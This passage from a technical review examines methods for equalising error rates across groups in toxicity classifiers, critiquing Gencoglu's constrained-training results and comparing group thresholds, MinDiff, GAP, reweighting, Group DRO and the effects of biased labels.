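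Gencoglu suggests that the constraints improved detection by regularising the network. If so, they should have increased $d$ on the test data, but $d$ increased only on Wikipedia.

The unconstrained classifier already treated old and new comments almost equally, with false negative rates 1.3 percentage points apart and false positive rates 0.4 points apart. It is hard to see how correcting such small differences could have raised recall from about 61% to 78% at the same false positive rate.

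Noise is a possible explanation. An average batch of 128 Wikipedia comments contains only about 1.5 toxic comments from 2015–2016, so the measured FNR for that group jumps between extremes and would almost always violate a tolerance of half a percentage point. The constraints may therefore have kept disturbing the weights and prevented the network from memorising its training data. In that case, random disturbances unrelated to the groups might have worked as well. Comparing training and test results would show whether the constrained network overfitted less, but Gencoglu reports only test results.

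The accuracy figures suggest another possible cause. They can be calculated from his tables, which count the test comments that both classifiers, only one, or neither got right.

| | Flag nothing | Unconstrained | Constrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | 88.6% | 83.7% | 90.2% |
| Tweets | 75.4% | 86.5% | 87.8% |
| Wikipedia | 79.2% | 89.8% | 93.8% |
| Gab | 92.0% | 87.7% | 91.7% |

On Civil Comments and Gab, the unconstrained classifiers were less accurate than a program that never flags anything. They flagged 21.9% of Civil Comments and 15.3% of Gab posts, about twice the share that was toxic. Such a classifier can still be useful, because a site may accept several wrong flags to catch one more attack. But ordinary training with a threshold of 0.5 doesn't normally produce one. Cross-entropy is lowest when scores match the chance that a comment is toxic, so more than half of the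 comments that score above 0.5 should be toxic. Only 39% of the flagged comments in Civil Comments and 34% in Gab were toxic.

One possible reason is overfitting, which makes a network's scores too extreme. Choosing snapshots by F1 may also contribute. Flagging one more comment raises F1 whenever that comment's chance of being toxic exceeds half the current F1, which is only about 26% for an F1 of 0.51, so this rule favours snapshots that flag many comments. But Gencoglu used the same rule for both networks, so it can't explain the difference between them by itself.

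Class weighting could explain that difference. Developers often give toxic comments extra weight in the loss because they are rare. On Civil Comments, weighting each toxic comment by 7.8 would give toxic and harmless comments equal total weight, and a score of 0.5 would then correspond to an 11.4% chance that a comment is toxic. Gencoglu doesn't mention such weights and states that both networks used the same settings. But constrained training with Google's TFCO library needs its own training loop, so class weights set for ordinary training wouldn't carry over automatically.

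Gencoglu observes that the constraints tended to lower the FPR at the expense of the FNR. He finds this understandable on Civil Comments and Gab, where most of the bias came from false positives, but has no explanation for it on the tweets and Wikipedia, where most of the bias came from false negatives. Class weights would explain it if only the unconstrained networks had them, because those networks would then flag more comments on every dataset, whatever the constraints required.

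He also used McNemar's test to check whether the difference in accuracy could be due to chance. The test uses only the comments that exactly one of the two classifiers got right. On Civil Comments, the constrained classifier was right on 5,849 of these and the unconstrained one on 1,888. A difference this large is almost impossible if both classifiers are equally accurate, and the results on the other datasets were also highly significant. But a program that flags nothing would also beat the unconstrained classifier on this test on Civil Comments, so the result doesn't show which classifier is better at recognising abuse.

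### Limits that the classifiers missed

The constrained classifiers didn't meet all their limits on the test data. Gencoglu acknowledges that error rates for several groups in the tweet and Gab data remained outside the tolerance. The equality differences measure how far outside they were on average.

- **Tweets.** The FNED of 1.316 means that the five languages' FNRs were on average 26 percentage points from the overall rate, while the tolerance was 15 points.
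- **Gab.** The FPED of 0.644 means that the three groups' FPRs were on average 21 points from the overall rate, and the tolerance was again 15 points.

The average understates the problem for the smaller languages. Since most of the hateful tweets are in English, the constrained classifier's English FNR can't be far from its overall FNR of 30%. The other four languages therefore differ from the overall rate by about 30 points on average. Gencoglu names high FNRs for Polish and Portuguese among the main sources of bias, so the classifier probably missed well over half of the hateful tweets in those two languages.

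The constraints did not reduce the inequality in false negative rates (FNR) between languages. FNED rose slightly, from 1.293 to 1.316, and the overall FNR rose from 21% to 30%. All of the reduction in total bias on the tweets came from false positives. To close the FNR gaps without harming English readers, the classifier would have had to flag more tweets in the small languages, but it flagged fewer tweets overall.

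The fixed embeddings may have made it impossible to meet the limits on error-rate differences between languages. Gencoglu points out that English dominates both the tweets and the data used to train the language model. The constrained classifier's MCC was 0.710 for English and between 0.300 and 0.335 for the other languages, so it could hardly have equalised their error rates without becoming much worse in English. The snapshot was chosen by F1, so it may also have violated the limits more than other snapshots did. Without figures for violations on the training data, we can't tell whether the optimiser failed to meet the limits in training or met them there but exceeded them on new tweets.

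Gencoglu correctly concludes that a classifier can become less biased without satisfying the constraints perfectly, but a site that had promised its users a tolerance of 15 points would have broken that promise.

### Differences of one or two comments

The Wikipedia test set has only about 140 toxic comments from 2015–2016, too few to confirm that the classifier meets its limits almost perfectly, as it appears to. When two groups cover all the comments, FNED is the difference between their FNRs, so the unconstrained value of 0.013 corresponds to about two of the 140 toxic comments. The FPED of 0.004 corresponds to about two of the 585 harmless ones. The 94.9% reduction, the largest in the paper, therefore amounts to roughly four comments.

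The unconstrained classifier's FNED was smaller than chance alone would usually produce. Even if the classifier's true FNR were the same for old and new comments, random sampling would give an average FNED of about 0.027, twice the observed value. This experiment therefore gives no evidence of a bias against recent comments that the constraints could have removed.

The constrained classifier's FNED of 0.001 on Civil Comments is also partly luck. The test set has about 1,000 toxic comments about men and 1,100 about women, so even if the true error rates for the two groups were identical, the average FNED would be about 0.02. A new sample would almost certainly give a figure higher than 0.001. The reduction in FPED is much more reliable because there are far more harmless comments, and chance would account for less than 0.01 of it.

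### What a rerun should compare

A better comparison would raise the thresholds of the existing unconstrained networks, using validation data, until their overall FPRs match those of the constrained networks. If the constrained networks still have smaller gaps between groups, the constraints reduce those gaps more than a threshold change can. If recall is also equal, they do so without making detection worse. On Civil Comments, the estimate above suggests an FPED of about 0.050 for the adjusted classifier and 0.031 for the constrained one, a much smaller advantage than the published difference.

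Each version also needs several training runs with different random starting weights. Gencoglu trained each network once, so his significance test can show that these two networks differ, but not that constrained training would usually produce the better one. Training a third set of networks with an ordinary penalty on large weights would test the regularisation explanation directly.

Anyone who repeats the experiment should first check the code for class weights. Gencoglu released the code and trained models, which makes this much easier than for most studies. The code may need some updating. Its Ecosyste.ms catalogue entry, *fair_cyberbullying_detection*, lists TensorFlow 2.0.0 and TFCO 0.2 among the required packages, and both date from around the time of the paper.

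### Google's experiments on Wikipedia comments

In *Wiki Talk Comments Toxicity Prediction*, Google's researchers tested constraints on a larger set of Wikipedia comments, with groups defined by topic. They trained a convolutional network, which looks for patterns in short runs of words, on 95,692 comments. Without constraints, its overall FPR was below 2%, but its FPR for comments containing terms related to sexuality was much higher. They then trained a second network with the FPR capped at 2% for each of the four topics.

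The cap greatly reduced wrong flags on comments about sexuality. Zaldivar describes the accuracy as almost unchanged, and the notebook mentions a slight dip. At the last check on validation data, the capped network's error rate was 4.7%, about half that of a classifier that flags nothing, and the highest FPR for any group was 1.9%. A version of the tutorial that TensorFlow published caps only the FPR for sexuality, and it also greatly reduces wrong flags with a slight loss of accuracy.

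Overall accuracy is a poor measure of the harm this cap can do. Toxic comments about sexuality make up only about 0.5% of the data. A network could meet the cap for this topic by never flagging a comment about it. Accuracy would fall by at most half a percentage point, but readers would lose all protection from abuse about sexuality.

The capped network missed many toxic comments. If its overall FPR was between 0 and 2%, its error rate of 4.7% means it missed between 30% and 48% of them. The notebook describes the false negative rates of both the unconstrained and the capped network as high, and its next experiment was meant to reduce them.

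That experiment used the worst-case objective, the average of the highest false positive rate (FPR) and the highest false negative rate (FNR). At the last validation check, this average was 0.199, compared with 0.5 for a useless classifier. On the test data, no topic had an FPR or FNR above 35%, though some narrower groups had much higher error rates. The network's FNRs were significantly lower than those of the other two networks, but its FPRs were higher and its accuracy was lower.

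The objective directly causes the loss of accuracy. About 90% of the comments are harmless, so with an overall FPR of 10%, false positives alone would make about 9% of all decisions wrong. The capped network made about half as many errors, counting both false positives and false negatives.

The comparison with the unconstrained network has weaknesses similar to those of Gencoglu's experiments. The researchers trained the unconstrained network to minimise cross-entropy in two passes through the data. They trained the constrained networks to minimise error rates in one pass, and added a second stream of comments about the four topics. They also chose the best of several snapshots of each constrained network, but used the last snapshot of the unconstrained one. They trained each network only once, so the experiments show that a cap can work but don't give a precise estimate of how much it reduces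 overall performance.

Constrained training can also be slow. The capped network took 18 minutes per pass through the data, while the unconstrained one took less than four. Part of the extra time went into processing a second batch at each step and checking the snapshots.

### A test that doesn't depend on a threshold

Narasimhan and colleagues trained networks to rank toxic Wikipedia comments above harmless ones and measured the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen toxic comment ranks above a randomly chosen harmless one. The AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it avoids the problem of different operating points, and flagging fewer comments can't improve it.

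The fairness constraint concerned comments containing the word "gay", 55% of which were toxic, compared with 9% of other comments. A network trained without the constraint too often ranked a harmless comment with the word as more toxic than a toxic comment without it. The constraint required the network to rank such pairs correctly about as often as pairs in which the toxic comment contained the word and the harmless one didn't.

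Constrained training reduced the difference between these two rates from 0.10 to 0.01, but it also lowered the AUC from 0.97 to 0.96. Reweighting the training comments reduced the difference almost as much, to 0.014, and kept the AUC at 0.97.

The same researchers did find one case where constraints seemed to act as regularisation. The task was to rank 200 candidates by their expertise on each of 48 topics. The unconstrained model relied heavily on gender and ranked women too high. Constraints reduced the difference between the groups from 0.96 to 0.10 and raised the AUC from 0.53 to 0.54. The researchers attribute the higher AUC to less overfitting, which is plausible for such a small dataset, but the gain was tiny and an AUC of 0.53 is hardly better than chance. Gencoglu trained a small network on about 283,000 comments from Civil Comments, so there was much less reason to expect a similar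 benefit.

### Equal accuracy instead of equal error rates

More recent work on toxic language has also used fairness penalties instead of constraints. *Finding Pareto trade-offs in fair and accurate detection of toxic speech* (Gupta, Kovatchev and colleagues, 2025) compared three such penalties on a set of 24,783 tweets, with groups defined by dialect, and on the part of Civil Comments about men and women.

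Their own penalty, called GAP, is the squared difference between two groups' average losses, with toxic and harmless comments weighted to count equally. Minimising it is meant to equalise accuracy between the groups. The other two penalties are meant to equalise false negative rates and false positive rates, respectively.

Without a penalty, a classifier based on the language model BERT was 88.8% accurate on the tweets, with a gap of 5.9 percentage points between the dialects. On Civil Comments it was 84.7% accurate, with a gap of 3.9 points between men and women. All three penalties narrowed the gaps and lowered overall accuracy. GAP lowered accuracy as much as the penalty for unequal FNRs did, but left gaps 0.9 points smaller on the tweets and 1.5 points smaller on Civil Comments. These figures are averages over five random starts, so chance affects them less than it would the results of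 a single run.

The researchers also trained a second network that generates classifiers for any chosen balance between accuracy and equal error rates. A site can then compare the trade-offs before choosing one, without training a new classifier for each. Accuracy again fell as the gap in error rates narrowed, whereas Gencoglu reports narrowing the gap without losing accuracy.

Equal accuracy can be a misleading goal, though. Raters labelled 96% of these tweets in African-American English as toxic, compared with 75% of those in standard American English. The BERT classifier was 84.5% accurate on the first group and 90.4% on the second. Only 4% of the African-American English tweets were labelled harmless, so harmless tweets wrongly flagged as toxic can account for at most 4 points of the 15.5% error rate. The other 11.5 points or more, at least 74% of the errors, were tweets labelled toxic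 that the classifier missed.

The easiest way to raise accuracy for speakers of African-American English is therefore to flag even more of their tweets. A classifier that flagged all of them would be 96% accurate for the group but have an FPR of 100%. A limit on the FPR would rule this out, which is a good reason to constrain the two error rates separately.

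## Other ways to equalise error rates

A site can train an ordinary classifier and then limit false positives and false negatives separately by giving each group its own threshold. Other methods change the training, either by adding a fixed penalty for treating groups differently or by giving more weight to some groups' comments. Most of these alternatives are simpler than constrained training, so constraints are worth using only if they achieve something the alternatives can't.

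### A threshold for each group

Suppose a classifier flags too many harmless comments about Muslims at a threshold of 0.5. If the site raises the threshold to 0.65 only for comments about Muslims, their FPR falls, their FNR rises, and nothing changes for other comments. Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed setting thresholds by group in their paper on equalized odds. The site measures each group's FPR and FNR at every threshold on held-out comments, then picks the thresholds that result in the fewest errors while giving every group the same rates.

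One threshold per group is enough to equalise one kind of error. Equalising both exactly usually takes some randomness, such as a threshold of 0.5 for two-thirds of a group's comments and 0.7 for the rest. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, allow a tolerance $r$ instead. Let $u_s$ be the FPR and $v_s$ the recall of group $s$. If both kinds of mistake count equally, the problem is

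$$\min \sum_s \bigl[P(s,\text{harmless})\,u_s + P(s,\text{toxic})\,(1-v_s)\bigr] \quad \text{subject to} \quad |u_a-u_b|\le r,\;\; |v_a-v_b|\le r$$

for every pair of groups $a$ and $b$. Each pair $(u_s, v_s)$ must also be one that the group can reach with some threshold or mixture of thresholds. This is a linear program with two unknowns per group, which standard software solves quickly. In the example that Cruz and Hardt plot, a tolerance of five percentage points removes the need for randomness.

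Their limit compares groups with each other, while Gencoglu's compares each group with the overall rate. The same program could enforce his version if every comment belongs to exactly one group, because the overall rates are then weighted averages of the group rates. The researchers' free Python package, error-parity, can also equalise recall alone or the FPR alone, according to socialfoundations' documentation page *Constraints*.

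### Eleven thousand models

Many researchers assumed such a simple procedure was worse than building fairness into training. Cruz and Hardt tested this by training 11,000 models on six sets of American survey data, with tasks such as predicting whether someone has a job or health insurance. They trained 1,000 models per dataset, using 20 methods with 50 random settings each. The methods included ordinary neural networks and decision trees, and versions with five kinds of fairness intervention. One of these, exponentiated gradient, is a two-player game with multipliers, much like the one Gencoglu used.

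Earlier comparisons were often unfair to thresholds. They required thresholds to equalise error rates exactly while allowing rival methods some tolerance, and they started from underlying models of different quality. To correct for the differences in quality, Cruz and Hardt "unprocessed" each constrained model. They reset its group thresholds to maximise accuracy without the constraint, which showed how good its scores were apart from the constraint. They then took the model with the most accurate scores on validation data and set group thresholds for it at every level of allowed inequality. On every dataset, it matched or beat all 1,000 models at every level, within 95% confidence intervals.

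On three of the five main datasets, the best scores came from a model trained with a fairness method rather than from ordinary training. Cruz and Hardt suggest that extra computation may partly explain this, since exponentiated gradient took about ten times as long to train as ordinary decision trees. Unprocessing would also be a good test of Gencoglu's networks, because it would separate any improvement in the scores from the change in operating point.

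Theory helps to explain why thresholds did so well. If a model's scores are close to the true probabilities, group thresholds are close to the best that any method can achieve. Modern decision-tree methods probably produce scores this accurate on survey data, but Cruz and Hardt didn't test text. A different threshold is enough to correct a toxicity classifier that scores all comments containing "gay" somewhat too high, but a classifier that can't tell friendly uses of the word from hostile ones needs better training.

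There is some evidence that adjusting outputs works for toxicity too. Baldini, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Your fairness may vary*, fine-tuned more than a dozen language models on news comments and social media posts, then adjusted the scores without retraining. They compared comments that mention religion, race or gender with comments that don't. In their best reported case, which was for religion, the adjustment halved the violation of equalized odds and reduced accuracy by 2%. They also found that fairness could vary more than accuracy between runs with different random starts, which is another reason to distrust comparisons of single runs.

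### When the site doesn't know the group

Group thresholds require the site to know a comment's group when it decides whether to flag the comment, while constrained training requires this only during training. In *Putting Fairness Principles into Practice*, Beutel, Chen and colleagues ruled out group thresholds for a Google product because few users had shared their demographics.

How much this matters depends on how the site defines its groups. A site can detect a comment's language automatically and already records its date, so thresholds would be easy to apply in the two of Gencoglu's four experiments that group comments in these ways. A word list or a second classifier can find the identities that a comment mentions, although the site then needs a rule for comments that mention several. Thresholds by dialect are much harder to defend. The site would have to guess a sensitive trait of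 the author before deciding whether to delete the post, and it could delete one post but keep another with the same score.

A classifier can also use the probability that a comment belongs to a group. Let $\eta$ be the probability that a comment is toxic and $\pi_a$ the probability that it belongs to group $a$, and suppose that these are independent once the text is known. The most accurate rule under limits on the groups' FPRs then flags a comment if

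$$2\eta - 1 > (1-\eta)\sum_a c_a \pi_a,$$

where each constant $c_a$ works like a multiplier on that group's limit. With one group and $c = 0.5$, the threshold for $\eta$ is 0.50 if the comment is certainly outside the group, 0.56 if the chances are even, and 0.60 if it is certainly inside.

LinearPost uses rules of this kind. In *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box*, Xian, Wan and Zhao (2025) compared it with MinDiff (a penalty method) and Reductions (a form of constrained training). They asked language models how likely each comment in Civil Comments was to be toxic and to mention each of five religions. They then trained small classifiers on the answers, aiming for equal FPRs across the religions. Across their five datasets, the three methods generally gave better trade-offs between accuracy and fairness than an uncorrected baseline. On Civil Comments, leaving out the religion predictions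 did not worsen the results.

This approach needs only a language model's output probabilities, so it works with closed models such as GPT-4o, whose weights a site can't change. *Inducing Group Fairness in Prompt-Based Language Model Decisions* (2024), from Google DeepMind, finds that established fairness methods work when researchers adapt them to prompted language models. A site moving from Perspective to such a model could therefore still correct its error rates.

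### Penalising correlation

Beutel and colleagues instead added a penalty to the training loss of their classifier, which decides whether content breaks a product policy. The new loss is

$$\sum_i L\bigl(y_i, f(x_i)\bigr) + \lambda\,\bigl|\mathrm{Corr}\bigl(f(x), a\bigr)\bigr|,$$

where $f(x)$ is the score, $a$ is 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else, and $\lambda$ is a weight that the developer chooses. The software computes the correlation only over harmless examples, because the aim is to equalise FPRs.

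Harmless examples from the first group were more often borderline, so the team compared groups among examples that human raters had scored similarly. With a linear model, the first group's FPR was 2.62 times as high as everyone else's. A small neural network lowered the ratio to 1.44 without any penalty and to 1.05 with the penalty. An adversarial method, in which a second network is trained to predict the group from the classifier's internal values, reached 1.04 but was less stable. For a second group, the penalty lowered the ratio to 1.11 without lowering that group's own FPR.

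Zero correlation only makes the groups' average scores equal. Suppose every harmless comment about one group scores 0.3, while 80% of harmless comments about another group score 0.2 and 20% score 0.7. Both averages are 0.3, but at a threshold of 0.5 the FPRs are 0% and 20%.

### MinDiff

Prost, Qian and colleagues (2019), in *Toward a better trade-off between performance and fairness with kernel-based distribution matching*, replaced the correlation with a measure of the difference between whole distributions. They call their family of penalties MinDiff. For scores $x_1,\dots,x_m$ from one group and $z_1,\dots,z_n$ from the other, the penalty is $\lambda$ times the maximum mean discrepancy

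$$\mathrm{MMD} = \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i,x_j) - \frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i,z_j) + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} k(z_i,z_j), \qquad k(x,z) = e^{-(x-z)^2/l^2}.$$

The function $k$ is close to 1 for similar scores and close to 0 for distant ones. The MMD is therefore zero only if scores are as similar between the groups as within them. For the two groups above, with $l = 0.1$, the MMD is about 1.09 out of a possible 2.

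On the Adult census data, an ordinary network was 84.5% accurate, and its FPRs for men and women differed by 12 percentage points. MMD reduced the gap to less than one point while keeping accuracy above 83%, but the correlation penalty never reduced it below two points. In a production classifier, one group's FPR was 5.22 times the majority's with the correlation penalty and 2.82 times with MMD. Neither penalty hurt overall performance.

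MinDiff becomes more demanding as groups are added. *Towards A Scalable Solution for Improving Multi-Group Fairness in Compositional Classification* (2023) calculates that each combination of a group and a prediction task needs its own stream of data, which multiplies the batch size. A toxicity classifier trained with MinDiff on eight groups would need eight streams.

A large network can also make the penalty useless. Veldanda, Brugere and colleagues tested MinDiff on photographs of birds and celebrities in *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime* (2022). Once a network was large enough to classify every training image correctly, every group's error rate on the training data was zero, so the penalty had no difference to correct, although the groups' error rates still differed on test images. Stopping training early helped, as did other ways of preventing the network from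 memorising its data. Constraints measured on the training data have the same weakness, which is why Cotter's team set the multipliers on separate data.

### Group Accuracy Parity

The GAP loss, which Gupta and colleagues developed for toxic speech, penalises unequal accuracy. Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Multi-Group Target Detection in Online Discussion*, write it for two groups as

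$$\mathrm{GAP} = \mathrm{OE} + \lambda\,(\mathrm{CE}_1-\mathrm{CE}_0)^2,$$

where OE is the overall loss and $\mathrm{CE}_1$ and $\mathrm{CE}_0$ are the groups' average cross-entropies.

An earlier version, *Fairly Accurate* (Kovatchev, Gupta and colleagues, 2022), trained a BERT-based classifier on tweets in African-American and standard American English. The accuracy gap between the dialects shrank from 6.1 percentage points to 0.1, and overall accuracy fell only from 92.0% to 91.5%. These may be training figures, because the FPRs published alongside the starting accuracy match the training figures in another table in the paper.

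The FPR for African-American English also fell on test data, from 13.3% to 8.8%, while the FPR for standard American English rose from 4.6% to 7.3%. However, the test set had only about 60 harmless tweets in African-American English, so the fall amounts to about three fewer wrongly flagged tweets. The classifier wrongly flagged about 20 more tweets in standard American English.

Equal accuracy is also a different goal from equal error rates. If two groups have the same FPR and FNR but different base rates $p_a$ and $p_b$, their accuracies differ by

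$$(p_a-p_b)(\mathrm{FPR}-\mathrm{FNR}).$$

The 2026 paper concludes that a classifier can equalise both accuracy and error rates only if the base rates are equal or its predictions are random. The formula also allows this when the FPR equals the FNR. For example, a classifier with both rates at 10% in every group is 90% accurate in every group. Toxicity classifiers rarely have equal FPR and FNR, so a site usually has to choose between equal accuracy and equal error rates.

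The same paper extends GAP to any number of groups by adding up the squared differences for every pair. The researchers tested this version on identifying which of seven groups a post is about, rather than on toxicity. The largest gap in balanced accuracy between groups fell from 21.9 points to 5.5. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of negative cases that the model gets right. A detector whose accuracy varies less between groups could help a site that wants to set a different threshold for each identity mentioned.

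### What a fixed penalty lacks

A constraint lets the site choose the largest gap it will accept, whereas a penalty requires it to find a suitable $\lambda$ by trial and error, as Cotter's team objected. Gupta and colleagues add that the loss and the penalty may be on different scales, so a developer can't tell from $\lambda$ how large the gap will be.

A multiplier falls once the gap is within the tolerance, so accuracy regains weight in training, whereas a fixed penalty keeps pushing the gap towards zero however small it already is. As Prost's team raised the weight on the correlation penalty, accuracy on the census data fell from 85% to 65%, which is worse than predicting the lower income for everyone.

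A penalty also can't enforce a limit on the gap. To keep the FNR gap below ten points, Veldanda and colleagues had to add group thresholds after training with MinDiff, so the site would again need to know the group. With a good weight, though, a penalty can match constrained training, as Kliachkin's team found on one of its census datasets. The main advantage of a constraint is therefore control over the gap, not necessarily higher accuracy at the same gap.

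### Reweighting and Group DRO

Reweighting makes small groups count for more in the loss. Surana defined each group by an identity and a label, such as harmless comments about Muslims, and gave every comment in group $g$ the weight

$$w = \frac{N}{G\,n_g},$$

where $N$ is the number of comments, $G$ the number of groups and $n_g$ the size of the group. With 160,000 comments in 20 groups, each comment in a group of 400 has a weight of 20, and each comment in a group of 130,000 has a weight of about 0.06. Every group then has the same total weight. Surana capped individual weights at 50 so that very rare groups wouldn't dominate.

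Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) adjusts the weights during training. After each batch, it updates each group's weight $q_g$ according to the group's current loss $L_g$:

$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\,e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_h q_h\,e^{\eta L_h}}.$$

Training then minimises $\sum_g q_g L_g$. If two groups start with equal weights and their losses stay at 0.9 and 0.2, the first group's share of the weight rises to 67% after 1,000 steps with $\eta = 0.001$. Neither method constrains error rates, which can differ between groups even when the losses are equal.

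Surana compared both methods with ordinary training on 200,000 comments from Civil Comments, using DistilBERT, a small language model. The AUC fell from 0.940 with ordinary training to 0.926 with reweighting and 0.928 with Group DRO. The next table shows by how many percentage points each group's total error rate exceeded the rate for comments that mention no identity, at a threshold of 0.5.

| Comments about | Test comments | Ordinary | Reweighting | Group DRO | Ordinary with group thresholds |
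|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White people | 276 | 19.9 | 21.7 | 20.5 | 19.7 |
| Black people | 146 | 16.7 | 22.8 | 14.7 | not reported |
| Gay and lesbian people | 129 | 16.5 | 12.6 | 13.7 | not reported |
| Muslims | 247 | 9.3 | 6.9 | 7.0 | 11.2 |
| Men | 506 | 5.1 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 4.7 |
| Christians | 474 | 3.8 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| Women | 566 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 3.8 | 4.7 |

Reweighting widened four of the seven gaps and Group DRO widened three. The groups are small, so many of the changes could be due to chance. For example, the increase for comments about white people under reweighting amounts to about five comments. Surana also used a single split of the data, and the paper's confidence intervals don't account for variation between training runs.

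Both methods did better than ordinary training at ranking harmless comments about white people below toxic comments that mentioned no identity. Ordinary training got this order right 78% of the time, reweighting 88% and Group DRO 87%. But both methods also moved toxic comments about white people down the ranking. With ordinary training, these ranked above harmless comments that mentioned no identity 95% of the time, and this fell to 83% with reweighting and 86% with Group DRO. The ranking within each group hardly changed, so the methods mostly shifted whole groups up or down, as a group threshold does.

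Both methods also made the scores less trustworthy. Group DRO made calibration more equal across groups by worsening it for the better-calibrated ones, while reweighting tripled the difference in calibration error between comments about white people and comments that mention no identity, from 7.7 to 23.2 percentage points. The share of harmless comments about white people that scored above 0.9 rose from 0.5% to 10.4% with reweighting and 9.3% with Group DRO. These confident mistakes would be serious on a site that automatically deletes high-scoring comments.

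Group DRO also made it harder to share the work with moderators. With ordinary training, handing moderators the 30% of comments on which the classifier was least confident lowered the error rate on the rest from 5.35% to 0.75%. With Group DRO, doing this raised the error rate on the rest.

However, this was not a good test of Group DRO. The method should move weight towards the groups with the highest losses, but 83% of the weight ended up on comments that mention no identity. Those comments make up 91% of the test data, so a batch of 16 contains only one or two comments that do mention one. If the software updates only the weights of groups that appear in a batch, the weight on the largest group grows at almost every step. Drawing more comments from small groups might have prevented this, as Surana acknowledges.

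### Why the group thresholds failed

Surana's group thresholds narrowed three of the five reported gaps by less than one percentage point and widened the other two. Surana attributes this to harmless comments with extreme scores, which no threshold can separate from toxic ones. But in the three groups with published figures, the ordinary classifier scored at most 0.5% of harmless comments above 0.9.

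More likely, Surana chose the thresholds to equalise total error rates. Changing a group's threshold can set its FPR or FNR to almost any level, but it can't reduce total errors below the minimum that the scores allow. If a group's comments are harder to classify and its threshold is already near the best one, no other threshold for that group will close the gap.

Groups can also differ in total error when their FPRs and FNRs are equal. If every group has an FNR of 40% and an FPR of 3%, a group with a base rate of 25% has a total error rate 6.7 points higher than one with a base rate of 7%. The experiment therefore doesn't contradict Cruz and Hardt, who equalised the FPR and recall.

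### Choosing a method

| | When the site needs the group | Can it set a limit on the gap? | What changing the balance requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained training | Training | Yes | Retraining |
| Group thresholds | Setting thresholds and every decision | Yes | Solving a small linear program |
| LinearPost | Fitting the rule | Yes | Fitting the rule again |
| Fixed penalty | Training | No | Retraining with a new weight |
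| Reweighting, Group DRO | Training | No | Retraining with new settings |

If software can reliably identify the group, as it can with languages, a site should try group thresholds first. They are easy to adjust, and Cruz and Hardt's results suggest that more elaborate methods are unlikely to beat them, although nobody has run a comparison of that size on text. LinearPost suits a closed language model better because it needs neither the model's weights nor the group of each new comment.

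Constrained training is most useful when the site has promised to keep error rates within a stated limit but has group labels only for its training data, with dialect the clearest example. Constrained training is also worth trying when the classifier's scores are poor within a group, since adjusting thresholds can't improve them, but the site should then check that the scores do improve.

A penalty such as MinDiff suits a team that wants smaller gaps but hasn't committed to a limit, especially if it has few groups and already knows a penalty weight that works. Reweighting may help a site where moderators read every comment in order of score and the main problem is that harmless comments about some groups rank too high, but it is a poor choice for automatic deletion. Surana's results give little reason to choose Group DRO for toxicity, at least until someone tests it with enough comments from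 every group in each batch.

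## Errors in the labels and in the groups

Constrained training and its alternatives all rely on two labels for each training comment, one for toxicity and one for group. If raters too often call one group's harmless comments toxic, a classifier can meet every constraint and still repeat the raters' mistake. If the group labels are wrong, the constraints equalise error rates across the wrong sets of comments.

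### Equal error rates on biased labels

Suppose a site has 1,000 comments in one dialect and 1,000 others, with 200 truly toxic comments in each set. Raters label the non-dialect comments correctly, but they mislabel 200 of the 800 harmless dialect comments as toxic because these contain words they mistake for insults. The classifier learns to flag comments containing those words. In both groups, it flags 90% of the comments labelled toxic and 5% of those labelled harmless.

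| | Dialect | Other |
|---|---|---|
| Truly toxic | 200 | 200 |
| Labelled toxic | 400 | 200 |
| FNR by the raters' labels | 10% | 10% |
| FPR by the raters' labels | 5% | 5% |
| FNR by the correct labels | 10% | 10% |
| FPR by the correct labels | 26% | 5% |

The classifier meets the constraints at any tolerance when error rates are measured against the raters' labels. But it flags 210 of the 800 harmless comments, including 180 that the raters mislabelled and 30 others.

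Wang, Liu and Levy (2020), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, derive a general formula. If a classifier satisfies equalized odds on the recorded labels, the true FPRs of groups $a$ and $b$ differ by

$$|\mathrm{FPR}_a-\mathrm{FPR}_b| = |\widetilde{\mathrm{recall}}-\widetilde{\mathrm{FPR}}|\cdot|\epsilon_a-\epsilon_b|,$$

where a tilde marks a rate measured on the recorded labels and $\epsilon_g$ is the share of group $g$'s harmless comments that raters label toxic. In the example this is $0.85 \times 0.25 \approx 0.21$. The better the classifier reproduces the labels, the larger the hidden gap.

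The formula assumes that the classifier flags mislabelled comments as often as other comments with the same label. That is plausible when the raters' mistakes are tied to particular words, but not when they are random, because the classifier can't learn random mistakes from the text. In that case, as in Blum and Stangl's model, the measured FPR is correct and the damage comes from constraints on recall. Suppose a classifier has the same true recall $R$ and FPR $F$ in both groups, and a share $q$ of one group's toxic labels are wrong. The measured recall for that group is $(1-q)R + qF$, which is $q(R-F)$ below the true value. If half of the toxic labels are wrong and measured recall may differ by ten points between the groups, $R$ can exceed $F$ by at most 20 points. If measured recall must be equal, $R$ must equal $F$, which means the classifier can't tell toxic comments from harmless ones.

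An experiment in the same paper shows this second problem. The researchers randomly flipped 30% of the women's labels in the Adult census data, then required equal recall. The gap in recall between men and women shrank from 4.7 percentage points to 1.8. But the FPR for men rose from 47% to 84% and their accuracy fell from 80% to 73%, although all the men's labels were correct.

### What raters disagree about

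The evidence that raters treat dialects differently goes back to Sap and colleagues' 2019 study. In one widely used set of tweets, the label "offensive" correlated at 0.42 with the estimated probability that a tweet was in African-American English. When the team asked new raters whether tweets in this dialect could offend anyone, 42.5% of the answers were "yes" when raters saw only the text, 33.1% when the instructions mentioned the dialect, and 30.1% when they asked raters to consider the author's likely race. The lowest figure isn't necessarily the most accurate, because some of the raters, who were about 75% white, may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced.

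A 2022 follow-up, which *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) summarises, measured the raters' own beliefs. Raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely to call anti-Black language toxic and more likely to call African-American English toxic. If a classifier made the same mistakes, checking it against these raters' labels would therefore hide both the attacks it missed and the posts it wrongly flagged.

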